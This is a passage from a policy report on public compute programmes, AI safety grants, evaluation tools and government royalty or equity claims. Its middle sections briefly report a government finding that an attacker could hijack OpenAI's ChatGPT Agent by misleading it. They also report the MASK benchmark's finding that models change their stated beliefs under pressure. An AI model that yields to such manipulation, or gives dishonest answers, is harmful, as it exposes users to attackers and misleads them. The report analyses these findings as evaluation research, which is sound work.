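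Reserving even one per cent of a gigafactory's capacity for safety research would provide almost 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, more than the whole compute budget of Britain's 2026 Open Access call.

### Silo AI, from a public supercomputer to AMD

The Finnish company Silo AI and researchers at the University of Turku used LUMI, a public EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, to train Poro and Viking, two families of language models for Finnish and other Nordic languages. They released the models under a licence that lets anyone use them, including for commercial purposes.

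In July 2024 the American chip maker AMD announced that it would buy Silo AI for about $665 million in cash. Silo AI's staff had trained large models on the LUMI supercomputer, which runs on AMD chips. Few people had that experience, and it was useful to AMD as it tried to compete with Nvidia.

Europeans kept the open models, which the buyer could not withdraw. The former shareholders received the cash, and AMD acquired the team. The $665 million also paid for a large staff of AI specialists and a consulting business with major corporate customers, so it does not measure the value of the public computing time. Silo AI might have found a buyer even if it had never used LUMI. Estimating LUMI's contribution fairly would require knowing how much machine time the company used and what AMD would have paid for it without that experience.

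The sale shows that a duty to publish and a public shareholding serve different purposes. Open release preserved the public's access to the models but could not keep the profits in Europe or stop the team from joining a foreign company. A public shareholding would have brought in some cash, but would not by itself have made the models open.

### Switzerland's Apertus

In Switzerland, public institutions built a model themselves. The two federal technology institutes, in Zurich and Lausanne, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to train Apertus on the centre's Alps machine. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also published the training data, the code, and copies of the model from different stages of training, and they let companies use the model commercially for free.

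Training the larger Apertus model on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 6 per cent of 10²⁶. Apertus was much smaller than the leading commercial projects of its time, but it shows that a public machine can produce a complete, usable model.

This is the most open arrangement described here, and it is especially useful for safety research. If an ordinary open model behaves dangerously, researchers can study its weights but usually can't find out which training texts were responsible. With Apertus, they can search the data and compare earlier versions of the model to see when the behaviour appeared. The project was not mainly about safety, but its openness lets outsiders do such studies.

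Companies can still profit from Apertus. The telecommunications company Swisscom offers the model to business customers on its own computers, and a foreign cloud company could do the same. The Swiss government owns just over half of Swisscom, so part of any profit may return to the state as dividends. The state would receive only whatever Swiss taxes a foreign provider owed.

### Subsidies in India, Canada and South Korea

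India, Canada and South Korea put more emphasis on building a domestic industry. The IndiaAI mission pays up to 40 per cent of the price of computing from approved suppliers for users that include start-ups and other companies as well as universities. Users pay the rest, which gives them a reason not to waste computing time, but poorly funded research groups may not be able to afford their share. China's city governments offer similar subsidies of 40 to 50 per cent through vouchers.

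Davies and Vipra list three conditions in India's scheme: users may not resell the compute, the government oversees the scheme, and the market helps determine who gets access. They list no duty to publish and no public shareholding. Since their survey, the government has chosen companies such as Sarvam AI to build large models for Indian languages with subsidised chips. A public stake would be easier to justify for these projects because they are much larger than those an ordinary voucher supports. It is unclear what share of the companies, if any, the state will receive.

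Canada announced a C$2 billion compute strategy in 2024. It funds public supercomputers for researchers, helps smaller companies pay for computing, and provides money to encourage private data centres. In the first large award to a company, the government offered up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models. Cohere planned to use a new Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. Canada could therefore strengthen a domestic AI company and gain a data centre, while CoreWeave and its chip supplier earned much of the revenue.

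In 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to compete to develop national AI models, led by companies including Naver, SK Telecom and LG. It planned to drop the weaker teams as the work progressed. The state helps with chips and data. Several of these companies are large enough to buy their own computing, so the state may be paying for work they would have done anyway. The contest may still be worthwhile if it leads them to publish models they would otherwise have kept private. Teams have released model weights, but it is unclear how far the programme obliges them to do so. Without an obligation, they could stop releasing them, as Meta could with its Llama models.

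### The terms compared

"Unclear" in this table means that the evidence does not settle the point. It does not mean that no such term exists.

| Programme | Price to users | Ownership and publication | Public stake | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: UKRI routes | Free; companies must fund part of the project | Users own results; the original terms require them to share useful findings | None announced | About 1,000 projects on Isambard-AI, across all routes |
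| Britain: Sovereign AI | Free to selected start-ups | Current terms for start-ups unclear | First refusal on some investments; shares in some companies | Up to 1 million GPU-hours each for the first six start-ups |
| EuroHPC and AI Factories | Free for research and small firms; fees for other commercial use | Researchers must publish; duties of small firms unclear | Not normally | Individual cases, such as Poro and Viking |
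| Switzerland: Apertus | Public institutions trained the model on a public machine | Weights, data and code open to everyone | Public institutions made the model | Two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights |
| India | Subsidy of up to 40 per cent | No publication duty in the 2024 survey | Unclear for large model projects | Time by type of user unclear |
| Canada | Public machines and subsidies | Unclear | Unclear | Up to C$240 million for Cohere |
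| South Korea | State-supported chips for chosen teams | Some open weights; extent of the duty unclear | Unclear | Five teams in the first round |

Of these countries, only Britain is shown here to guarantee computing time to a government safety institute. The size of that guarantee is unknown, so it does not prove that safety comes first, and the largest British allocations with published figures went to science projects and start-ups. The ratings in the final table are therefore based on each programme's stated priorities and known awards. The Indian, Canadian and Korean ratings are the least certain, because they depend on a few prominent awards and may miss safety research that universities do with ordinary allocations.

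| Programme | Safety research | General science | Domestic companies | Record that would most improve the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | High priority, unknown share | High | High and rising | GPU-hours used by the AI Security Institute |
| EuroHPC and AI Factories | No clear priority | High | Medium to high, especially small firms | GPU-hours by purpose and type of user |
| Switzerland: Apertus | Indirect benefit from full openness | High | Low, though companies may use the model | Safety studies that use the model |
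| India | Low | Medium | High | Contracts with model developers |
| Canada | Low in the compute programme | Medium to high | High | Division of time between researchers and companies |
| South Korea | Low | Low to medium | High | Release duties in the teams' contracts |

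## Who benefits when public money pays for AI safety research?

Publicly funded safety research is usually meant for companies to use. A technique that stops models from helping hackers, for example, protects people only after the companies that run the models adopt it. Critics often see a loss to the public when a company profits from publicly funded research, but companies' use of safety research is usually how the public benefits from it.

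### How a safety method differs from a drug

Much of the benefit of AI safety goes to people who are not customers. If a model refuses to help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients benefit without paying the AI company. By contrast, a patient who takes a drug usually gets most of the benefit, so the drug's maker can charge for much of what it is worth. Vaccines are an exception, because they also protect people who don't take them.

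Suppose a method for monitoring a model costs its developer $2 million a year to run. It saves the developer $1 million a year in lawsuits and lost customers, and spares other people $10 million of harm. Society would gain $9 million a year, but the developer would lose $1 million, so it has no financial reason to use the method even if it can get it for free.

Now suppose publicly funded researchers find a way to run the monitoring for $500,000. The developer gains $500,000 a year by adopting it, and other people avoid $10 million of harm. The developer adopts the method because it is profitable. A royalty of $600,000 a year would make it unprofitable, so the developer would not use it and the harm would not be prevented.

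Governments make a similar argument for their own programmes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the AI Forge research programme with NSF and the government's AI testing centre. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says some problems matter greatly for national security but "lack immediate commercial payoff", so industry underfunds them. The programme aims to make research on these problems less risky, so that leading AI companies will invest in it too. The UK government argues that solving alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, would remove one of the largest barriers to using AI and keep Britain competitive.

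There are two reasons for caution. A company may respond to better monitoring by taking more risks, for example by letting its AI agents handle customers' bank accounts. And public money may pay for research that companies would have done anyway. Eight leading AI companies helped choose AI Forge's research problems at a workshop in January 2026. Their involvement makes them more likely to use the results, but it also raises the question of why they don't pay for more of the work themselves.

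### Inspect, a free tool for testing models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote software called Inspect to run its own tests of AI models, and released it to everyone in May 2024. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect* describes the three parts of a test: a dataset of tasks and target answers, a solver that puts the tasks to the model, and a scorer that grades the results. The MIT licence allows anyone to use, change or sell the software, and it still applied to UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released in September.

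Many organisations have adopted Inspect. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* counts more than 240 contributors to its code and more than 200 ready-made tests in a companion library, Inspect Evals. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months. METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) reports that many of the largest AI laboratories also use it, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

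These laboratories save the cost of writing similar software themselves. The public loses nothing by this, because one group's use of software does not stop others from using it. The public also gains, because a government and a company that run the same test with the same code can check each other's results. But wide use of a testing tool does not prove that models have become safer, because a company can still release a model that does badly on the test.

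Free software also needs maintenance. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the evaluator Apollo Research explains that it first worried about the effort of switching and about losing control over major decisions. It adopted Inspect partly because it expected the Inspect team to maintain the software for at least a few years.

Funding for the library of tests was less secure. In 2025 AISI paid the non-profit Arcadia Impact to maintain it. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal to private donors, describes a contract worth £53,000 for September to November. Arcadia had asked for enough to employ three full-time-equivalent staff, but could afford only 1.2. It expected to have about two thirds of the engineering time it needed to respond promptly to most bug reports and proposed changes. Donors gave $50,000 to cover the gap.

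The British and American governments' own testers used the library, so this was a small sum for an important tool. But each user could hope that someone else would pay, the same problem that leads markets to underfund research. A London non-profit now maintains the library and accepts code only from approved contributors, according to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*.

### Who owns the results of safety grants?

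A government can also pay outside researchers to develop safety methods. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, funds research on keeping AI systems under human control. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. In the United States, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited universities and non-profits to propose ways to give strong assurances that AI systems are safe. AI Forge is newer, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes its first funding cycle.

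| | Alignment Project | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £27 million, partly from companies and charities | $20 million planned over two years | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle |
| Awards | 60 projects | 11 projects sharing $10.9 million, announced in 2024 | No active projects listed in August 2026 |
| Length of projects | Usually 6 to 24 months | Up to three or four years | 12 months |
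| Who owns the results | The recipient | Normally the recipient, under the Bayh-Dole Act and general grant rules | Results shared under an open-source licence |
| Who else may use them | The Alignment Project and anyone it sub-licenses | The government, for its own purposes | Everyone |

These terms matter most if a university wants to license a safety method to only one company. Suppose five developers each have 200 million users, and one of them gets exclusive rights to a method that stops models from helping with cyberattacks. The other 800 million people would have to switch to that company's model to benefit. Worse, a criminal could use one of the other four models, so a hospital that might be attacked would be hardly any safer. With a drug, by contrast, each patient who takes it benefits even if nobody else takes it.

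Exclusive rights to a safety method can therefore seriously harm the public, especially when the danger comes from the least protected model. They are easier to justify when development is expensive.

The Alignment Project's terms offer some protection. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the project receives a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. If a university gave one developer exclusive rights, the project could apparently still license the method to the other four. The US government's licence under Bayh-Dole would not help the other developers, because it covers only the government's own purposes.

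But it is unclear who may use the British licence. The Alignment Project is a coalition that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and the terms do not specify whether each member can use the results or whether AISI alone decides who can. Publication rules also vary from case to case. For-profit applicants may receive venture capital, and their investors may want to keep commercially sensitive findings private.

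The companies' contributions reduce the cost to taxpayers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Amazon provided £5 million of cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The contributions may also give the companies some influence. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A company could favour problems that affect its products over ones that might embarrass it, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

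Open Philanthropy, a large private charitable funder, recommended $5 million for the American NSF programme of safety grants, a quarter of the planned budget.

AI Forge has the most open terms of the three. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) told universities not to respond if they were unwilling to share their intellectual property. It described sharing "among AI Forge forum participants", preferably under an open-source licence. That preference matters because the participants include leading AI companies, and if only participants received the results, the public would be paying for research it could not use. The later instructions call for permissive open-source licences, which would let everyone use the results.

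It is too early to judge what the Alignment Project and AI Forge have produced. In February 2026 the British government expected to open a second round of the Alignment Project that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants.

### Chatbot Arena and vLLM

Public research can also become a company. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023 to compare language models. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model, and a model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64 per cent of the time. The site measures people's preferences more than safety, but it became one of the most influential public tests of AI.

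The founders formed a company, LMArena, in 2025. It raised $100 million that May at a valuation of $600 million, and another $150 million in January 2026 at $1.7 billion. The company sells more detailed evaluations to AI developers, while the public can still use the site and see the rankings for free. The researchers had also released code and some of the data.

The paying customers are therefore companies whose models the site ranks. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the firms that issue bonds pay for the ratings. But some of Chatbot Arena's problems began before it was commercialised. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena was still a university project at the time. LMArena disputed parts of the study.

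Private testing can inflate a rating even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer privately tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance makes their measured ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high. If the developer publishes only that result, the public will mistake the extra points for better quality. A public evaluation that becomes a paid service can still be useful, but people outside the company need enough information to detect such selection.

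The same Berkeley laboratory produced vLLM, free software that makes language models cheaper to run. A model stores intermediate results in a chip's memory as it writes. Earlier systems set aside a long block of memory for each request, and much of it stayed empty. vLLM divides the results into small pieces and stores them wherever there is room. Its developers found that this let a machine handle two to four times as much work at the same response speed.

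Safety researchers can use vLLM to run more tests on the same chips, although it is not itself safety research. Cloud companies can save far more because they own the complementary assets. In January 2026, vLLM's creators announced a company, Inferact, with $150 million from investors who valued it at $800 million. The existing software remains free under an open-source licence.

It is hard to say how much taxpayers contributed to either project. Berkeley is a public university, but in their papers the researchers mostly thank technology companies and investors for funding. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of those investors, supported both projects and later helped lead investments in both companies. Neither company's valuation therefore measures what private investors made from public grants.

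The University of California got a stake in LMArena because its investment office paid for shares, as the British fund would have to do if it used its right of first refusal.

### Government tests of companies' models

A government can also use public money to test a company's product. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American agreements that let government staff test major new models before and after release, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It had already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

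Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. The centre has since changed its name again but still relies on voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls the centre industry's main point of contact in the government for testing.

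Expert testing by public employees can help a company and its customers at the same time. In 2025 the centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for misleading the AI could have succeeded about half the time in taking control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, which protected its users from a serious risk.

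A rich company could, and perhaps should, hire its own testers to find ordinary security flaws. The case for government testing is stronger where officials know things that private testers do not, such as classified information about weapons. Government testers also have less reason to please the company, although they may soften their criticism if they fear losing access.

Secrecy is sometimes necessary, because publishing a working attack before the developer fixes the flaw would help criminals. But if a finding stays secret after the fix, other developers may leave the same flaw in their products, and the public cannot tell whether the tests are any good. Officials can often publish the method without the dangerous details. For example, NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift, which means how much AI improves people's ability to do something,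 such as make a weapon.

Dependence on companies is harder to avoid. A company that can refuse access to its models can influence which questions researchers study. Outside researchers often see only a model's answers. The company can also close their accounts, which makes this access a poor basis for a three-year project. Open models reduce this dependence, but results from them may not apply to the most capable private models.

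AI Forge promises university researchers access to leading companies' models. One of its research problems is working out why an AI system failed after a long series of actions, without seeing inside the model. Progress on this problem would make outside researchers less dependent on companies, though they would still need permission to use the models.

### When safety research makes models more capable

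A common objection to publicly funded safety research is that much of it also makes AI more capable. If so, taxpayers may be paying for product development, and the research may hasten the risks it is supposed to reduce.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly to make AI follow human wishes. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The technique helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

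The Alignment Project has also funded work that could have both safety and commercial benefits. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict. This could help developers steer a model away from bad behaviour. The researchers will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance, which any AI company would want.

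Ren and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability tests in *Safetywashing*. They collected scores from dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined them into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that accounts for the most variation between models. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

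The table shows how this works with five imaginary models:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6D ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. D is 2 for test A, which gives a correlation of 0.9, and 26 for test B, which gives −0.3. A company could therefore expect a better score on test A, but not on test B, just by making a more capable model.

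Ren and colleagues found that many real safety tests resembled test A, including tests of moral knowledge and of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores on others, such as some tests of bias, did not follow capability in this way. The team warned that companies could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety, and recommended that safety researchers concentrate on goals that can be measured separately from capability.

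The method has limits. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, which would produce a correlation even if capability did not improve safety. A low correlation does not make a test useful, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability. The study is from 2024, so its figures describe models that are now well out of date.

Later work showed that better tests can separate safety from capability. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and another group of colleagues distinguished honesty from accuracy. They first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it appeared to believe, then pressured it to say something else. A model that gives a wrong answer both times is mistaken, but one that changes its answer under pressure is dishonest. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so greater capability had not solved this safety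 problem, and a test that only counted true answers would have hidden it.

A funder can apply the same idea to a new method. Suppose the method raises a model's safety score from 60 to 80 and its capability score from 70 to 78. If models usually gain 1.5 points of safety for each point of capability, the funder would expect 12 of the 20 safety points from the capability gain alone. The other 8 points are better evidence that the method improves safety beyond the effect of greater capability.

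Defenders of the research reply that a safety method has to work on capable models that people want to use. A model that refuses every request is very safe, but nobody would use it, and a method that controls only weak models may fail on strong ones. Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 research, argued in 2023 that companies would soon have found something similar anyway, and that the research was a necessary step towards better safety methods.

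That reply is convincing about why some overlap is unavoidable, but it could be used to justify almost any capability research. NSF's 2023 programme sensibly excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks, though a project could still qualify if it improved both. Companies already have good reason to pay for performance, so public money does more good when it funds safety benefits that don't depend on better performance.

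### When researchers leave for industry

Companies can also gain by hiring people whose training taxpayers paid for. If a graduate with a safety grant joins an AI company and makes its models safer, the public may still get what it paid for. The public loses more if the graduate switches to making models more capable, or can no longer publish.

Even when specialists join a company's safety team, universities and governments have fewer of the people they need to check the company's claims. If eight of ten new specialists join AI companies, those companies may become more careful, but only the other two can independently tell the public whether that has happened.

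People also move into government. AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Christiano joined the American institute in 2024. Some continue the same work after leaving government. JJ Allaire, who created the Inspect software at AISI, founded Meridian Labs, which now develops it with the institute, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*.

Nobody has published figures that show the overall balance. Funders could learn much of it by asking former grant holders where they work, what they work on and whether they can still publish. Grant length probably matters too. An Alignment Project grant may last only six months, and an AI Forge project lasts one year. A young researcher on either may have to look for the next job soon after starting, and AI companies can usually offer a permanent one.

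## Should the government take royalties or equity?

A government that gives out research grants or free computing time usually has no financial claim on what people make with them. To get one, it can charge royalties on an invention or take equity in a company. Congress nearly chose royalties in 1980, and the Trump administration revived the idea in 2025.

### The clause that Congress dropped

The bill that became the Bayh-Dole Act had a section called "Return of Government Investment", whose terms appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's December 1979 report, *University and Small Business Patent Procedures Act*. If a university or small firm earned more than $70,000 in a year from licensing an invention, the government would receive 15 per cent of the excess. Income from non-exclusive licences generally would not count, which gave universities a reason to prefer them. If the owner sold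 products itself, the government could negotiate up to 5 per cent of sales above $1 million a year, until it had recovered what it spent on the invention. Another draft, *Return of Government Investment*, set the licensing threshold at $2.5 million and the government's share at up to 10 per cent.

If the professor's training method had earned the university $1 million in one year from an exclusive licence, the 1979 version would have given the government $139,500. It might also have given the government about $50 million of the $336 million that Stanford made from its Google shares, if the sale counted as licensing income.

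The committee's motive was more political than financial. It had no evidence that anyone had made windfall profits from federally funded inventions, but it thought the clause would reassure the public. It did not want to "turn Government support of R&D into a strictly business proposition". Most witnesses accepted the principle. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 4 in April 1980, with the clause still in it. *Senate Passes Patent Policy Bill, S. 414* (1980), in BNA's Patent, Trademark & Copyright Journal, reports that Senator Russell Long called the bill one of the most radical "giveaways" he had seen, and that Birch Bayh defended the bill by citing the clause.

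The final Act, which Congress passed later that year, omitted the clause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act* (2012), Congress considered repayment an unnecessary obstacle that would be hard to administer, and accepted taxes, jobs and economic growth as the public's return. The Bayh-Dole Coalition adds that federal agencies asked for the change because tracking the licences would cost them more than they would collect. The Coalition's president, Joseph Allen, helped draft the Act as a young congressional staffer (Robertson, 2026, *Joseph Allen on keeping the Bayh-Dole Act's legacy alive, 45 years later*). He is therefore well informed, but he is also one of the law's main defenders. The hearings the Congressional Research Service cites all took place before the Senate vote, so they document the objections but not the final decision.

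The agencies' objection is weaker today. Universities already report their inventions through an online system, and agencies can ask for each invention's gross royalties every year.

### Lutnick's proposal to take half

In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the government take half the benefit from university patents it had paid for. He argued in Axios' *Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue* that a private investor who put up all the money would get half the profits. He planned to start with a few universities and then reach a "master deal" with the rest. He expected the money to pay for Social Security and to reduce or eliminate the federal deficit.

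NIST, part of Lutnick's department, warned in a broad funding notice on 24 September that recipients might have to pay royalties or otherwise share revenue "to ensure a return on investment to the Government" (quoted in Zhang and McKenzie 2025, *FYI science policy briefs*).

It is unclear how far an agency can go without a new law. Zhang and McKenzie say that taking half the profits would seem to violate the Bayh-Dole Act. The lawyers Chan and Tierney argue in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal* (2026) that agencies could write royalty terms into new grants. That looks doubtful for an ordinary university grant, because the Act requires universities to spend what remains of their royalties on research or education. Companies have no such duty, and the Act does not cover "other transaction" agreements, so NIST could apply its term to those more easily.

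The 50 per cent share does not appear to have become policy. In January 2026 IPWatchdog's *Secretary Lutnick's Royalty Grab* reported that Lutnick was urging the White House to issue an executive order. In the July 2026 issue of *The Bayh-Dole Bulletin*, the Bayh-Dole Coalition complained of an "explosion of initiatives" affecting federal research but did not mention a royalty share, which it would have had good reason to attack. NIST's notice is therefore the government's main step so far, and it is unclear whether any award has used the revenue-sharing term.

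### How much would half bring in?

Federal agencies obligated about $102 billion for basic and applied research in the 2023 fiscal year, according to GAO. Half of all university patent and licence income would have covered less than 2 per cent of that:

| Income the government shares | Its half | Compared with $102 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All 2023 income ($3.6 billion) | $1.8 billion | 1.8% |
| All 2024 income (about $2.7 billion) | $1.35 billion | 1.3% |
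| 63 per cent of 2023 income | $1.13 billion | 1.1% |

The last row is the fairest estimate for 2023, because not all of the income came from federally funded inventions. When NIH looked for a figure for *A Plan to Ensure Taxpayers' Interests are Protected* (2001), the universities' annual survey did not report income from those inventions separately. The plan cites Jensen and Thursby's finding that 63 per cent of inventions at the universities they surveyed came from federally funded research. The federally funded share of income could be higher or lower, since a few inventions earn most of the money.

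All these figures are income before costs. Suppose a university earns $10 million from licences, spends $2 million on patents and staff, and gives inventors a third of the remaining $8 million, leaving about $5.3 million for research. If the government took half of the original $10 million, the university would keep only about $300,000. If the government took half of the $5.3 million instead, each would get about $2.7 million, but the national total would be far below $1.8 billion.

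Lutnick's hopes for Social Security are unrealistic. According to a calculation reported by Insight Into Academia, $1.35 billion would fund Social Security for less than half a day. Universities receive only about 2 per cent of what their licensees sell, so a government that wanted substantial revenue would have to claim a share from the companies rather than from the universities.

### The case for a public share

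The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that the state often takes the biggest risks in developing a technology, while private investors receive most of the rewards. Andrea Laplane and Mazzucato argue in *Socializing the Risks and Rewards of Public Investments* (2020) that governments help create new markets as well as repair market failures, and should share in the gains as other investors do. The public's reward could be royalties or shares, but also lower prices or a promise to reinvest profits.

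Two loans show the problem that government equity is meant to solve. The US government lent $465 million to the electric car maker Tesla and guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers bore most of the loss. Tesla repaid its loan early, with interest, in 2013 and became one of the world's most valuable companies, but the government's rights to buy Tesla shares lapsed when the company repaid. Tesla is an easy pick only in hindsight, though, and a government that had demanded shares from every borrower would also have owned shares in Solyndra.

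Thomas Woodson proposes a scheme in *Issues in Science and Technology* that would let companies use publicly funded patents for free until they recovered their initial costs. They would then pay perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of net profits until they repaid some multiple of the public investment. Companies with very high revenue, for example above $500 million a year, would pay about 20 per cent of their profits until the patents expired. The money would go into a science fund, which could pay for public supercomputers, among other things.

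The scheme avoids the most harmful kind of charge because young companies would pay nothing. But profit is hard to define. The Senate committee changed its clause from after-tax profits to gross income in 1979 to avoid "difficult accounting problems". A growing AI company can also have billions of dollars in revenue and no profit for years.

The top tier might also apply to few companies. When Congress asked NIH how to protect taxpayers' interests, NIH examined all 47 drugs with at least $500 million in annual US sales and could link only four to technologies it had funded. AI would be harder still, because many valuable models are protected by secrecy rather than patents, and a claim that lasts only as long as a patent would not cover them.

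Dean Baker, replying in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that a government share leaves the patent monopoly in place. A drug company would still have reason to charge high prices and exaggerate its product's benefits, and the government would profit from both.

### Do taxes already repay the public?

The two most prominent opponents of Lutnick's plan are the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose donors include technology and drug companies, and the Bayh-Dole Coalition, whose members include universities and the biotechnology industry. Both represent groups that could lose money under the plan, but their arguments are worth considering.

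Opponents of a government share of patent royalties warn that universities would license fewer inventions. The Association of American Universities says that many of its members' licensing programmes barely break even and could not survive a 50 per cent charge. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Impacts of Proposed Patent Royalty Tax* (2025) reports that 94 per cent of the coalition's members expected universities to struggle to maintain their licensing, but a poll of its own members is weak evidence. The fall in Norwegian start-ups after professors lost part of their rights to their inventions is better evidence that income matters, though it concerns inventors' income, and the government could leave their share untouched.

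The plan is also somewhat circular. Universities must already spend their remaining royalties on research or education, so the government would be taking research money to recover the cost of research. Chan and Tierney suggest returning part of the government's share to the same university or field, which would reduce the harm but leave less for the taxpayer. They would also let universities volunteer to share royalties in exchange for government help with patent lawsuits, which could benefit both sides if the help made the patents more valuable.

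The opponents' most important argument is that taxes already give the public a return. A venture capitalist writing in Fortune (2026) points out that the government taxes the profits of licensees, the wages of their staff and the gains of their investors. At the current federal rate of 21 per cent, a company with $100 million in taxable profit pays $21 million. In effect, the government has a share of the profits without having to choose the company or negotiate a contract.

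The usual figure for these taxes is less convincing. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports opponents' claim that university research parks generate about $33 billion a year in federal taxes, which ITIF's Stephen Ezell puts at 20 times what half the royalties would bring in. But many companies in these parks do not depend on a university licence, and many would pay taxes somewhere else if the parks did not exist. A better comparison is with the federal taxes generated by university licensing itself, which IPWatchdog estimates at about $6 billion a year. If the government gained $1.8 billion in royalties, its total revenue would rise unless those taxes fell by more than 30 per cent, and nobody has shown whether they would.

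A company that built its product on a public grant also pays the same tax rate as one that paid for its own research, so it pays nothing extra for the public's contribution. People who think the public is owed an investor's return will want more than taxes, but those who mainly want public research to be used will see the equal treatment as an advantage.

### Israel's repayable grants

Israel has charged royalties on public research grants for decades. Its Innovation Authority pays part of the cost of a company's research project. If the project leads to a product, the company pays the state royalties, typically 3 to 5 per cent of sales, until it has repaid the grant with interest. The company owes nothing if the product fails.

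Suppose a company receives $1 million and later sells $5 million of the product each year. At a 4 per cent royalty it pays $200,000 a year, so it repays the grant in five years, or slightly longer with interest. The grant agreement identifies the project and the royalty depends on sales, so the state does not have to trace a patent or calculate a profit. The same method could work for computing time. A start-up that received $300,000 of GPU-hours could repay that amount from sales of the model it trained.

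The state cannot make a large profit this way. If it gives ten companies $1 million each and four succeed, it gets back $4 million plus interest. The royalties cover only part of the research budget. Lutnick's plan, by contrast, would put no limit on what the government could collect from a successful invention.

The Israeli rules also generally require companies to get permission before moving funded technology abroad, and companies may have to pay several times the original grant. These restrictions protect the public if a foreign company buys the business, but they can lower the price buyers will pay and lead some founders to refuse the grants.

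In the 1990s, Israel gave up much of its possible profit to attract venture capital. Through a programme called Yozma, the state invested in private venture funds and let its partners buy out its share at roughly cost plus interest, which most of them did. The government mainly wanted to create an industry, and it judged that letting private investors keep the gains would achieve this faster.

### What shares in twenty start-ups might earn

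Equity has no such ceiling. Suppose a public compute programme gives each of 20 AI start-ups 150,000 GPU-hours, worth $300,000 at $2 an hour, and the state receives 2 per cent of each company in return. The total cost is $6 million. Each start-up has a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth $1 billion and is otherwise worthless.

One success would make the state's 2 per cent worth $20 million. On average, one of the 20 companies would succeed, so the expected return is:

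20 × 0.05 × 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million

Even with these favourable odds, there would be about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 start-ups fail and the programme earns nothing. With 100 start-ups, the chance would be below 1 per cent, but the computing would cost $30 million.

The expected return also depends heavily on the assumptions. A company that needs more money sells new shares, which dilutes the existing ones. If later sales halve the state's stakes, its expected return halves too:

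| Chance of success for each company | Final stake | Expected return on $6 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | $20 million | 36% |
| 5% | 1% | $10 million | 36% |
| 1% | 2% | $4 million | 82% |
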